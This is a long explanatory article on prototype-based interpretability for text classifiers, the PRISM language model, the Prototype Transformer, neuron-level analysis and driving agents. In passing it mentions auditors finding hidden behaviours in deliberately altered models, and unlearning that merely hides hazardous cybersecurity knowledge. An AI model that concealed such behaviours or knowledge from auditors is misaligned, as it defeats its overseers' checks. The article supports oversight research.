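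Participants knew in advance that the prediction was wrong, so this task doesn't test whether people notice errors, which participants had struggled to do with bird photographs. The answer key is also doubtful. The researchers agreed among themselves on which prototype caused the error, but a match that looks odd may not be the one that led the LSTM to the wrong prediction. The researchers could have checked by replacing "but eh" with a complaint and running the LSTM again.

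The most encouraging user study comes from *ProtoTEx* (2022), a model that detects propaganda by comparing whole passages. Das, Gupta and colleagues collected 540 responses to 20 examples, half of which the model had misclassified. Participants saw the five training examples that best represented the evidence behind each prediction. The researchers report that these explanations helped non-experts recognise propaganda. People may find this easier than naming a bird, because they can read the examples and judge whether the passage uses the same technique.

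### Shorter pieces

ProtoLens (Wei and Zhu, 2025) looks for the relevant words within a sentence. It slides a window, typically five words wide, over the text and measures how similar each position is to each prototype. A small network then estimates where the similarity peaks and how far the relevant span extends. The model compares that span with the prototype and adds up the weighted similarities, so an auditor can again check the last step by hand. Three training sentences illustrate each prototype.

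The preprint *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) shows the benefits and risks of comparing text with prototypes. In a positive film review, the span "highly entertaining flick" has a similarity of 0.708 and a weight of 0.985, which adds 0.70 points to the score. In a negative review, the preprint's model, ProtoLens, matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype illustrated by "I stopped watching it halfway through". The classification was correct and the span contributed to it, but the two passages shown as similar nearly contradict each other, since one viewer finished the film and the other did not.

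ProtoLens reached 90.3% on IMDb. Wei and Zhu compare this with 87.1% for ProtoryNet with a frozen encoder, but ProtoryNet scored 91.4% when fine-tuned. Their black-box baseline is also weak, since it scored 84.6%, lower than a classifier that counts words. When Nareti and colleagues ran ProtoLens, it scored 91.1%, 1.5 points below a fine-tuned BERT, a language model roughly the same size as ProtoLens's encoder.

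### The same language model with and without prototypes

Nareti and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they tested six language models both alone and as the encoder of their own prototype model, ProtoSiTex. ProtoSiTex splits sentences at commas and semicolons, which would separate the comment about the view from the one about the staff in their example. The two tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to identify which of eight aspects of a hotel a review discusses, often several at once.

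| Language model | Films, alone | Films, with prototypes | Hotels, alone | Hotels, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed v2 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 83.1 | 81.3 |
| ELECTRA | 95.1 | 95.1 | 86.8 | 84.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 96.3 | 96.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| XLNet | 94.7 | 94.9 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3 | 96.5 | 81.3 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.7 | 96.9 | 84.1 | 78.5 |

The film columns give accuracy in per cent, and the hotel columns give the F1 score on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the eight aspects.

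Using prototypes did not lower scores when there were two possible answers. On the hotel task, it lowered them by 1.7 to 5.6 points with every language model except RoBERTa-Large, which ProtoSiTex normally uses. Three older designs, ProSeNet, ProtoryNet and ProtoLens, each had a balanced accuracy of 50% on the hotel task, no better than guessing, but they were built for tasks with one label per text.

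ProtoSiTex gives up some transparency in its last step for accuracy. It connects the prototypes to the labels with a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, and Nareti and colleagues call the model only "semi-interpretable". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarises the training phrases nearest to each prototype. An auditor who reads only these summaries depends on a second black box to learn what the prototypes mean.

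The loss of accuracy can be much larger when a design requires comparison by distance. *ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) turns each document into an image, with one row per sentence and one coloured pixel per word, so that its prototypes preserve the order of sentences. On a ten-class task, these prototypes beat ordinary vectors by 4.3 to 11.8 points, but the model was still 20.6 points less accurate than standard text networks. The gap closed when the researchers kept the images and replaced the comparison with an ordinary classifier, so the loss came from the comparison.

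### From sorting text to writing it

All these models choose from a short list of labels. To explain the large language models now in use, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, train a separate prototype model to imitate a language model's classifications. For a hotel review with three sentences, their score sheet reads

0.92 × 0.95 (cleanliness) + 0.88 × 0.80 (service) + 0.75 × 0.60 (breakfast) ≈ 2.02 points for positive,

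against 0.45 for negative. The sheet is easy to check, but it describes the imitation. On average the two models agree 89.6% of the time, almost exactly the rate in Rudin's argument against explanations of this kind, and in one combination of model and dataset only 70.2%. What was interpretable by design in ProtoryNet has become a post hoc explanation.

Even this method applies only to language models that classify text. A model that generates text chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a stored review can't serve as a precedent for every "the" and "of". Wei and Zhu expect that ProtoLens would need significant changes even for translation or summarising. Researchers have begun to build prototypes into text generators, as in *Prototype Language Models* (2026), but these prototypes need not be sentences. In *Prototype Transformer* (2026), Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues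 propose a model whose prototypes are trained vectors with no training examples attached.

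## PRISM: a language model with prototypes in its output layer

In July 2026, Dan Ley and colleagues at Harvard University and Guide Labs published *Prototype Language Models*, which describes their model PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling). PRISM writes text one token at a time, using prototypes to choose each token from about 50,000 words and pieces of words. The researchers want an auditor to be able to find which training data made a harmful or false output likely.

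### Choosing the next token

The backbone, a transformer, reads all the tokens so far and computes a vector z, the final hidden state, for the current position. The output head W is a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by z gives that token's score, or logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

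Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the actual next token. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the right token), and lower is better. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

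A direct copy of ProtoPNet would treat every token as a class and give each prototype a weight for each token. For the largest PRISM, with 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of 50,259 tokens, that would require 823 million weights, more than half as many as the whole backbone has. PRISM instead makes each prototype a vector of the same kind as z, so the model's existing output head can convert it into token scores. The prototypes add only 26 million values to a model of 1.56 billion, and training runs at 97% of the normal speed.

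### Rebuilding the hidden state

At each position, PRISM goes through four steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between z and every prototype and sets negative values to zero.
2. It keeps the k highest values, called activations, and sets the rest to zero. In the largest models k is 32.
3. It multiplies each active prototype by its activation and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of z.
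4. It subtracts this copy from z. What remains is the residual r.

The logits are then

logits = Wr + a₁(Wp₁) + a₂(Wp₂) + a₃(Wp₃) + …

where a₁ is the activation of prototype p₁, and so on. Wp₁ is a fixed list of token scores that belongs to the prototype and is the same in every text. Only the activation changes from one position to the next. Activations are never negative, but a prototype can still count against a token, because its list can contain negative scores.

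Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers. Suppose z is (3, 4) and the prototypes are (4, 0) and (0, 5). The activations are 0.6 and 0.8, the copy is (2.4, 4), and the residual is (0.6, 0). If the output head's row for "help" is (1, 2) and its row for "bit" is (2, 1), the score sheet looks like this:

| Token | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | 2.4 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 11.0 |
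| bit | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

"Help" wins because of prototype 2, since "bit" is ahead in the other two columns.

The sheet's exact sum is less reassuring than it sounds, because the residual is defined as whatever the prototypes leave over. The total therefore always equals Wz, the logit of an ordinary language model. Replacing the prototypes with random vectors would change the columns but leave the totals at 11.0 and 10.0. Deleting all the prototypes from a finished PRISM and multiplying z by W directly would produce the same text.

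In ProtoPNet, by contrast, the last layer's only input is the similarities to the prototypes. PRISM's prototypes explain a prediction only if the residual contributes little to it and each prototype has a definite meaning. The formula doesn't ensure either condition, so training has to.

### Four terms in the training objective

PRISM's training minimises

cross-entropy + λ₀ × residual + λ₁ × R₁ + λ₂ × R₂

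where the λs are again weights.

- Cross-entropy keeps the model good at predicting the next token.
- The residual term is the squared length of r, averaged over all positions. It pushes the prototypes to account for as much of z as possible.
- R₁ pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of training text.
- R₂ pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype.

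R₁ and R₂ serve the same purpose as the two terms that kept prototypes close to real images in the 2017 digit classifier. Without R₁ and R₂, the prototypes would be an arbitrary set of useful directions.

Ley and colleagues show the difference R₁ and R₂ make in a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable values), trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In a story where someone makes a "big, yummy cake", the prototype that contributed most to the word "cake" favoured *tiger*, *gorilla*, *child* and *cat* without R₁ and R₂, and *cake*, *pastry*, *batter* and *dessert* with them. Adding R₁ and R₂ also raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99. Cross-entropy rose only from 1.244 to 1.251, so making the prototypes more readable barely worsened this small model's predictions.

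PRISM has no projection step, so its prototypes are not copies of anything in the training data. The researchers omitted the step because only one token follows any given position in a training text, whereas a prototype should stand for a range of possible continuations. They treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster and show its nearest neighbours. These neighbours are close in the larger models, where the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest hidden state is between 0.94 and 1.00. But an auditor examining a suspect prototype has no single source to look up and has to judge what a sample of its neighbours have in common.

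### A sentence about Timmy

The paper's main example comes from TinyStories. Timmy has learned that when something breaks, "it can be fixed with a little", and the model has to continue. It gives a high probability to *help*, *bit*, *glue*, *love* and *patience*. The score sheet displays four of the 16 active prototypes:

| Prototype | What it seems to stand for | Tokens it supports here |
|---|---|---|
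| P605 | Idioms and set phrases | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Abstract ways to repair something | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

*Help* gets most of its score from P76 and P497, while *bit* depends mainly on P605. The nearest training passages for P884 are about care and love, effort, and creativity. Breaking down the scores by prototype separates two reasons for continuing the sentence, the fixed phrase "a little bit" and the meaning of the story. This is an advantage over an ordinary language model, which would output the same probabilities without the breakdown.

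The chart combines the other 12 active prototypes and the residual in a single column called "Other", so a reader can't tell how much of a token's score bypassed the prototypes, and this is the information an auditor most needs.

### Accuracy on two collections of text

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM in four sizes and compared each with a black-box baseline. They used two collections of text, FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages, and part of Nemotron-CC, which is also from the web, with code and scientific text added. All the baselines trained on 10 billion tokens. The scores are averages over seven multiple-choice tests of reading, science and common sense.

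| Training text | Parameters | PRISM's training tokens | PRISM's score | Baseline's score | PRISM's perplexity | Baseline's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 10 billion | 42.91 | 44.23 | 23.56 | 21.45 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 10 billion | 44.88 | 46.20 | 20.22 | 17.83 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 10 billion | 45.22 | 47.35 | 18.38 | 16.18 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 10 billion | 48.95 | 48.89 | 15.96 | 15.24 |
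| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 10 billion | 47.32 | 49.67 | 17.90 | 15.50 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 50 billion | 49.75 | 49.67 | 15.26 | 15.50 |

The tie at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu is the best result, but it may be due more to tuning than to size. Ley and colleagues describe it as a later, stronger run, with twice as many prototypes as the smaller models and half the weight on R₁ and R₂. PRISM's perplexity in that run was still 5% higher than the baseline's.

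On Nemotron-CC, PRISM caught up with the baseline only after training on five times as much text. The paper lists no baseline trained on 50 billion tokens, which would presumably have improved too. It correctly describes PRISM's losses as within 2.5 points, but guessing on these seven tests would give an average of about 36. The Nemotron baseline scored about 14 points above that, so a loss of 2.35 points is about a sixth of the baseline's margin over guessing.

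### Tracing a prediction to training data

Training data attribution means estimating which training examples made a given output more or less likely. The most direct way is to remove an example, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive to repeat for billions of examples. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead:

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ h

The gradient g lists how the loss on the output in question would change with each parameter, or adjustable value, in the model, and h lists the same for a training example. If g and h point in the same direction, learning from the example probably made the output more likely. The matrix H corrects for how changing one parameter alters the effect of changing another. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, H has more than two billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

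PRISM makes the problem smaller by counting only the influence that passes through the prototypes. Each position in a training text activates at most k prototypes, so its gradient is zero for the rest. For each active prototype, the gradient depends mainly on how strongly the position activated it and how wrong the prototypes' prediction was at that position. The software can compute these values once, store them, and reuse them for every later question.

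With the 124-million-parameter model, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a leading approximation for ordinary models, on the same graphics processor. Almost all the gain came from the stored records. When the software had to compute them afresh, PRISM was only twice as fast as EK-FAC.

R₁ and R₂ also help here because they reduce how often unrelated prototypes are active together. The condition number of the matrix describing this overlap fell from about 62 million to 456, so a small error can distort the result much less.

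It is much less clear that the fast answers are right. The stored records recovered about 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%. The rankings also overlapped with those of EK-FAC, but EK-FAC is itself an estimate, and the comparison covered only five passages of text. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the supposedly influential examples, which Ley and colleagues leave to later work.

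The method also holds the backbone and the residual fixed, so it gives no credit to a training text that affected when the backbone activates a prototype but did not change the prototype itself. The researchers acknowledge that retraining could change the backbone in this way. The effect could be large, since the backbone contains more than 98% of the parameters.

### Reweighting prototypes

If prototypes carry usable information, adjusting their weights should change the answers in predictable ways. Ley and colleagues froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu. For each test, they used the training questions to fit a small correction that raised or lowered the contributions of active prototypes, then measured accuracy on other questions.

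For comparison, they did the same with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a trained model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. It had as many features as PRISM had prototypes and learned them from PRISM's hidden states.

| Test | PRISM's accuracy | Change with prototypes (points) | Change with sparse autoencoder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
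| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 41.86% | +1.38 | +1.51 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 35.20% | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 30.38% | +1.12 | −0.94 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 54.88% | +6.39 | +1.70 |
| Average | 40.58% | +2.72 | +0.32 |

More than half of the total gain comes from ARC Easy, and without it the average gain would be 1.5 points. The sparse autoencoder did slightly better than the prototypes on HellaSwag, and it trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with 10 billion for the prototypes. Neither method gave consistent gains on tests with two possible answers, which the researchers left out of the average. The comparison favours prototypes, but it's too uneven to show how much better they are.

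The corrections are at least easy to read. In one example, the question was what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb that gives similar light. The model first answered "white light". Suppressing a prototype for colour and brightness and boosting two for electricity and heat changed the answer to "heat". The software then retrieved web pages that activated the same prototypes, including one on how such bulbs turn electricity into heat.

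The retrieval shows only that this page activates the same prototypes, and it happened after the answer had changed. A reader could easily mistake the page for the source of the model's knowledge. In another example, the corrected answer is that the green parts of a living thing absorb light, but one of the two passages offered as evidence is about solar cells.

### Suppressing sexual content

The researchers also used prototypes to reduce sexual content in the model's output without retraining it. They compared each prototype's highest-scoring tokens with a list of sexual keywords, which flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. During generation, they subtracted the flagged prototypes' token scores, weighted by each prototype's similarity to the current hidden state. They generated 50,000 pairs of texts, one with this step and one without, and another language model rated each text from 0 (little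 or no sexual content) to 2 (substantial). The average rating was 0.668 without the step and 0.154 with it. Of the 555 pairs whose text was rated 2 without the step, none was rated 2 with it, and 475 were rated 0.

The ratings for writing quality hardly changed (1.010 and 1.003 out of 2), but they were already low. A rating of 1 means the text is understandable but awkward. After a prompt about explicit material, the adjusted model rambled about cameras and portrait mode, and this text got a 1, like the original.

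Two details qualify the average results. The researchers subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, although subtracting it once would have cancelled what an active prototype had added. The experiment therefore shows that adjusting the prototypes is an effective way to change the model's behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that the prototypes were the source of that behaviour. Also, of the 17,170 texts that had no sexual content before the adjustment, 2,060 (12%) got a higher rating after it.

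The keyword search also flagged prototypes for general language about gender. One has *woman*, *girl*, *female*, *male*, *transgender* and *lesbian* among its strongest tokens. Suppressing it could make the model avoid these subjects altogether, which would not show up in the ratings. Ley and colleagues mention the false positives and suggest that people review the flagged prototypes. That would be feasible for 86 prototypes, unlike the thousands in some image models.

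### How much the residual carries

To find out what bypasses the prototypes, Ley and colleagues removed the residual from the small TinyStories model. Cross-entropy rose from 1.25 to 1.89, so perplexity nearly doubled. Removing the prototypes instead raised cross-entropy to 9.33, a perplexity of about 11,000. They correctly conclude that the prototypes account for most of the model's predictive performance, but an auditor also needs to know how much of the prediction bypasses them.

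By another measure, the residual contributes little, since 94% of the positive support for the correct token in the same model came through the prototypes. An auditor who saw only that figure would probably ignore the residual, but without it the model is almost twice as uncertain. Even a small residual can decide between close candidates, as a single point can decide between *help* and *bit*.

The researchers also varied the number of active prototypes. The last column gives the correct token's average position in the active prototypes' lists, weighted by how much each prototype contributed to that token. A low number means the prototypes point specifically to that token.

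| Active prototypes per token | Perplexity | Perplexity without the residual | Position of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 43.1 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so ordinary tests give no reason to choose one setting over another. An explanation with eight prototypes is short and specific but leaves out a lot. Using 64 makes it far more complete, but the prototypes are vaguer and there are eight times as many to read.

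These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the models were trained with a residual, and models trained without one might perform better. For the 1.6-billion-parameter models, the paper reports that the prototypes closely reconstruct the hidden state, but it doesn't report how removing the residual changes the predictions.

The amount an auditor would have to read is also a problem. The models with up to 760 million parameters use up to 256 prototypes per token, which would mean up to 25,600 activations for a text of 100 tokens, or 3,200 with 32 prototypes per token. The paper reports no study with people, so nobody knows whether auditors can use the prototypes to predict the model's output or find its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, wrote the prototypes' short names, which Ley and colleagues intend only as summaries of surface behaviour.

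### What made the prototype active?

The paper's gallery of typical prototypes suggests a deeper limitation, which is that a prototype may capture the kind of token that comes next without identifying the correct one. One prototype completes place names after "San". Its highest-scoring tokens are *Francisco*, *Diego*, *Antonio*, *Jose* and *Bernardino*, and one of the training passages displayed with it mentions "The Riverwalk in San", where the correct completion is *Antonio*. Another prototype supplies years. Its example is a passage about when America entered the Second World War, but it scores *1945* higher than the correct year, *1941*.

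Each prototype narrows the choice to a sensible group of tokens, but its list is fixed and favours the wrong member of the group in both cases. If the model still predicts the right tokens, other active prototypes or the residual must have corrected the choice. Both depend on the backbone, which has already connected the Riverwalk with Antonio by the time it computes z. An auditor investigating a false statement would want to see that connection, but PRISM's output layer shows only its result.

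Ley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose adding prototypes inside the backbone, so that an auditor could see which earlier prototypes activated the later ones, but they have not built such a model. ProtoPNet has the same limitation, but it matters less there because a bird classifier uses its backbone mainly to describe what is visible in a photograph, while a language model's backbone also contains its knowledge and whatever reasoning it does.

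### Prototypes that stand for no example

The Prototype Transformer, which Yordanov and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has prototypes in every layer. They have a different function, however. An ordinary transformer passes information between tokens by self-attention, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The Prototype Transformer replaces this with 32 channels per layer, each with a trained vector as its prototype. Tokens write to a channel if they resemble its prototype, and later tokens read from it by the same kind of comparison. What a channel contains is a weighted average of what earlier tokens wrote:

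content = Σ βⁿ w v / Σ βⁿ w

Here v is the information from an earlier token, w is how strongly that token matches the prototype, n is how many tokens ago it came, and β is a number between 0 and 1 learned for each channel. A token's weight halves at every step when β is 0.5, and about every 69 steps when β is 0.99. Channels with short memories tend to deal with punctuation and common words.

Nothing in training pulls these prototypes towards real examples, so despite the name they are not precedents in the sense of case-based reasoning. The researchers interpret a prototype by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly, a method that can also be used on a component of an ordinary model.

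The Prototype Transformer also loses more accuracy than PRISM. At the larger of two sizes, its perplexity was 29.5, 14.3% higher than the 25.8 of a standard LLaMA-style transformer. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 67.6, compared with 71.6 for the standard transformer. However, a language model that judged samples of their writing preferred the Prototype Transformer's. The models are very small and were trained on a sample of about 250 million tokens.

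Yordanov and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to count the unrelated themes in the ten passages that most strongly activated each prototype. Prototypes mixed 3.9 unrelated themes on average, slightly fewer than the 4.3 for the better of two sets of sparse autoencoder features from the standard transformer. Blocking a prototype that seemed to stand for women lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, but by only 3.1% on average. The researchers warn against trusting the prototypes' labels too much.

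### Reading an ordinary model afterwards

The language models now in widespread use contain no prototypes, and people who want to inspect them have to work with the finished models. In recent years their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are applied post hoc, while PRISM's prototypes are part of the model's design, but both methods express a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors plus an error. PRISM's distinguishing claims are that its vectors stay close to real examples and that the backbone is trained along with them.

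Some evidence suggests that training the prototypes jointly with the rest of the model matters. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an already trained TinyStories model, the prototypes provided 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% under joint training. Their average similarity to the nearest hidden state was at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 under joint training. Replacing the final hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction also raised cross-entropy less in PRISM (0.26) than in the ordinary model (0.47).

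Either method is needed only if individual neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron here is a single number that the backbone computes in one of its layers, together with the fixed vector it adds to the hidden state when active. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable.

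Several results from 2026 contradict this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

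Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that many apparent mixtures are neurons that began by responding to one pattern and came to respond to related ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". All this is a working hypothesis from preliminary audits, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

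In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts depend on many neurons, most of which stand for something related to the fact. PRISM lacks this kind of information about the Riverwalk.

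Even when individual neurons are readable, the model as a whole is not, because so many are active at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of one model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons had to stay on in 23 open models to keep the loss within the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

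PRISM's 32 prototypes look very compact by comparison, but they cover only the last step, while the neurons cover every layer. An auditor has to choose between a short account of the output and an account of the whole computation that is too long for a person to read, though software can search it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

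These methods work on existing models, which is a large practical advantage over PRISM, which requires training a new model from scratch. However, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the Goodfire results hold for those companies' unpublished designs. PRISM's advantage is that it links a prediction directly to training text, which a neuron's description doesn't do. How well that link identifies the texts that mattered is still untested.

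Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. PRISM's suppression of sexual content can't remove knowledge either, because it changes only the token scores and leaves the backbone unchanged.

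## Prototype explanations for driving and game-playing agents

The prototype wrapper network, or PW-Net, adds prototypes to a network that is already trained, whereas PRISM requires training a new language model. Kenny, Tucker and Shah designed PW-Net for agents, which are programs that make a series of decisions, each affecting the situation they face next (*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, 2023).

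### From a state to an action

In the video game CarRacing, an agent has to drive round a track as fast as possible without leaving the road. At every moment it receives a state, here the picture on the screen, and responds with an action, a set of numbers for steering, acceleration and braking. The rule that turns states into actions is its policy. The agent learns this policy by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The game awards points, known as reward, and training makes actions that earned more reward more likely. Since no one gives the agent rules for when to brake, there is no written rule to consult to find out why it braked.

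The policy is a neural network. Its backbone, usually called the encoder in this field, turns the state into a vector z, and a last layer turns z into an action. PW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the last layer. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, describe the steps:

1. The encoder computes z from the current state.
2. For each prototype, a separate small network, the projection, converts z into a vector that the software can compare with that prototype.
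3. ProtoPNet's formula converts the squared distance into a similarity.
4. The software multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each action.

Kenny, Tucker and Shah set the prototypes and the weights by hand, and train only the projections until the wrapper's actions are close to the original agent's.

Ecosyste.ms' copy of the code's documentation, *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, lists four driving concepts: left turn, right turn, accelerate and brake. Its example is a car whose state is most similar to the prototypes for turning left and accelerating. With invented numbers, that decision could look like this:

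| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.5 | 1.10 | −1 | −1.10 to steering |
| Right turn | 4 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 to steering |
| Accelerate | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 to acceleration |
| Brake | 9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 to braking |

Steering comes to −0.88. Borzillo and colleagues' own version of the wrapper passes this number through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). The result is about −0.7, so the car turns left fairly sharply while accelerating.

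### Reward with and without the wrapper

In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) compared the original agents with PW-Net and with their own version, which selects the prototypes automatically. Each environment has its own reward scale, and higher is always better.

| Environment | Original agent | PW-Net | PW-Net with automatic selection |
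|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 |
| BipedalWalker (a walking robot) | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 |
| HumanoidStandup (a simulated body getting up) | 74,930.50 | 74,980.37 | 75,112.60 |

The wrapper costs little or no reward. PW-Net's clearest loss is in Pong, where it scored 1.35 points less than the original agent.

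Agents that earn equal reward can still behave differently. When Borzillo and colleagues ran PW-Net on Pong, it chose the same action as the original agent 88.9% of the time. If the wrapper plays the game, its explanations are faithful because the similarities produce the action. If the original agent plays and the wrapper only explains it, the wrapper is the kind of imitation Rudin warned about, and some of its explanations are for actions the agent did not take. This distinction may be why Kenny, Tucker and Shah call their agent interpretable by design while Vamshi and Yang describe the same design as post hoc.

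*This State Looks Like That* (2026) avoids the imitation by training an agent, ProtoSAC, with prototypes from the start. Each prototype has its own range of likely actions, and the agent mixes these ranges according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. ProtoSAC matched the standard version of the same algorithm on eight control tasks.

Kenny, Tucker and Shah also tested PW-Net with users and found that those who had it were better at judging when to trust the agent, and did better at the task, than those who had a black box or a standard explanation. Vamshi and Yang describe the finding as evidence that hand-picked prototypes help people predict both successes and failures.

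### Choosing the prototypes automatically

People can easily pick a typical left turn from a set of screenshots. In HumanoidStandup, however, the state is a long list of numbers and the action has 17 parts, which control the body's joints. Few people could say which state is typical of any of those parts. Vamshi and Yang add that picking prototypes by hand is costly and hard to scale, and that the results are often inconsistent across environments.

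Their method runs the trained agent and saves the encoder's vector and the action at each step as a record. It then sorts the records into classes by the largest component of the action. If the car steers left by 0.7 and accelerates by 0.2, the record belongs to the class "left".

A small network then learns to convert each recorded vector into a list of 50 numbers. Each class also gets a proxy, a trainable point in the new space. One part of the training objective pulls records towards the proxy of their own class and pushes them away from the others. The other part preserves the shape of the data. It assumes that the records lie on a curved surface that is nearly flat over short distances, and treats two records as similar if they lie close together on the same flat piece:

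similarity = 1/(1 + o²)ᵃ × 1/(1 + p)ᵇ

Here p is the distance along the flat piece and o is the distance away from it. With a = 4 and b = 0.5, a record one unit along the piece has a similarity of 0.71, while a record one unit away from it has a similarity of 0.06. The software computes the similarity in both directions and averages the results. Training then moves similar records together and dissimilar ones apart.

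At the end, as in ProtoPNet's projection, the real record nearest to each proxy becomes the prototype for that class. The wrapper starts training only after this step, with the prototypes fixed. The selection takes about two hours on one graphics processor if the similarity calculations run in parallel.

Vamshi and Yang separate the two stages because learning the prototypes and the actions together had worked badly. In their tests, an earlier variant of PW-Net that did this scored −10.23 in CarRacing, and using cluster centres as prototypes scored −1.56. But joint learning worked for Borzillo and colleagues, who started from cluster centres, continued to train them along with the wrapper, and let several actions share a prototype. Their version scored 219.35 in CarRacing, compared with 218.41 for the original agent.

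The reward table shows that automatic selection is safe, but not that it is better than picking by hand. Only CarRacing and Pong had hand-picked prototypes, and for those two, Vamshi and Yang reused PW-Net's 2023 results instead of rerunning it. The large gain in Pong is therefore the difference between a new run and an old one. In the other four environments, a simple rule chose PW-Net's prototypes, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

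Sorting by the largest part of the action also ignores whether that part is positive or negative, so pushing a joint hard forwards and hard backwards fall into the same class. CarRacing avoids this problem because left and right are separate classes, but in HumanoidStandup a single prototype may have to represent two opposite movements.

### Predicting when the car will fail

Vamshi and Yang then tested whether the automatically selected prototypes help people anticipate what the agent will do. They recruited two groups of 25 people and showed both the same 20 scenes from CarRacing. Ten came from the standard game, where the agent drove safely, and ten from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, where it failed. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone rated on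 a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

In the familiar scenes, both groups gave similar ratings, so the prototypes made no difference to accuracy. In the unfamiliar scenes, the group with prototypes was more accurate. Its ratings were closer to the unsafe outcome, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang report no significance test, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

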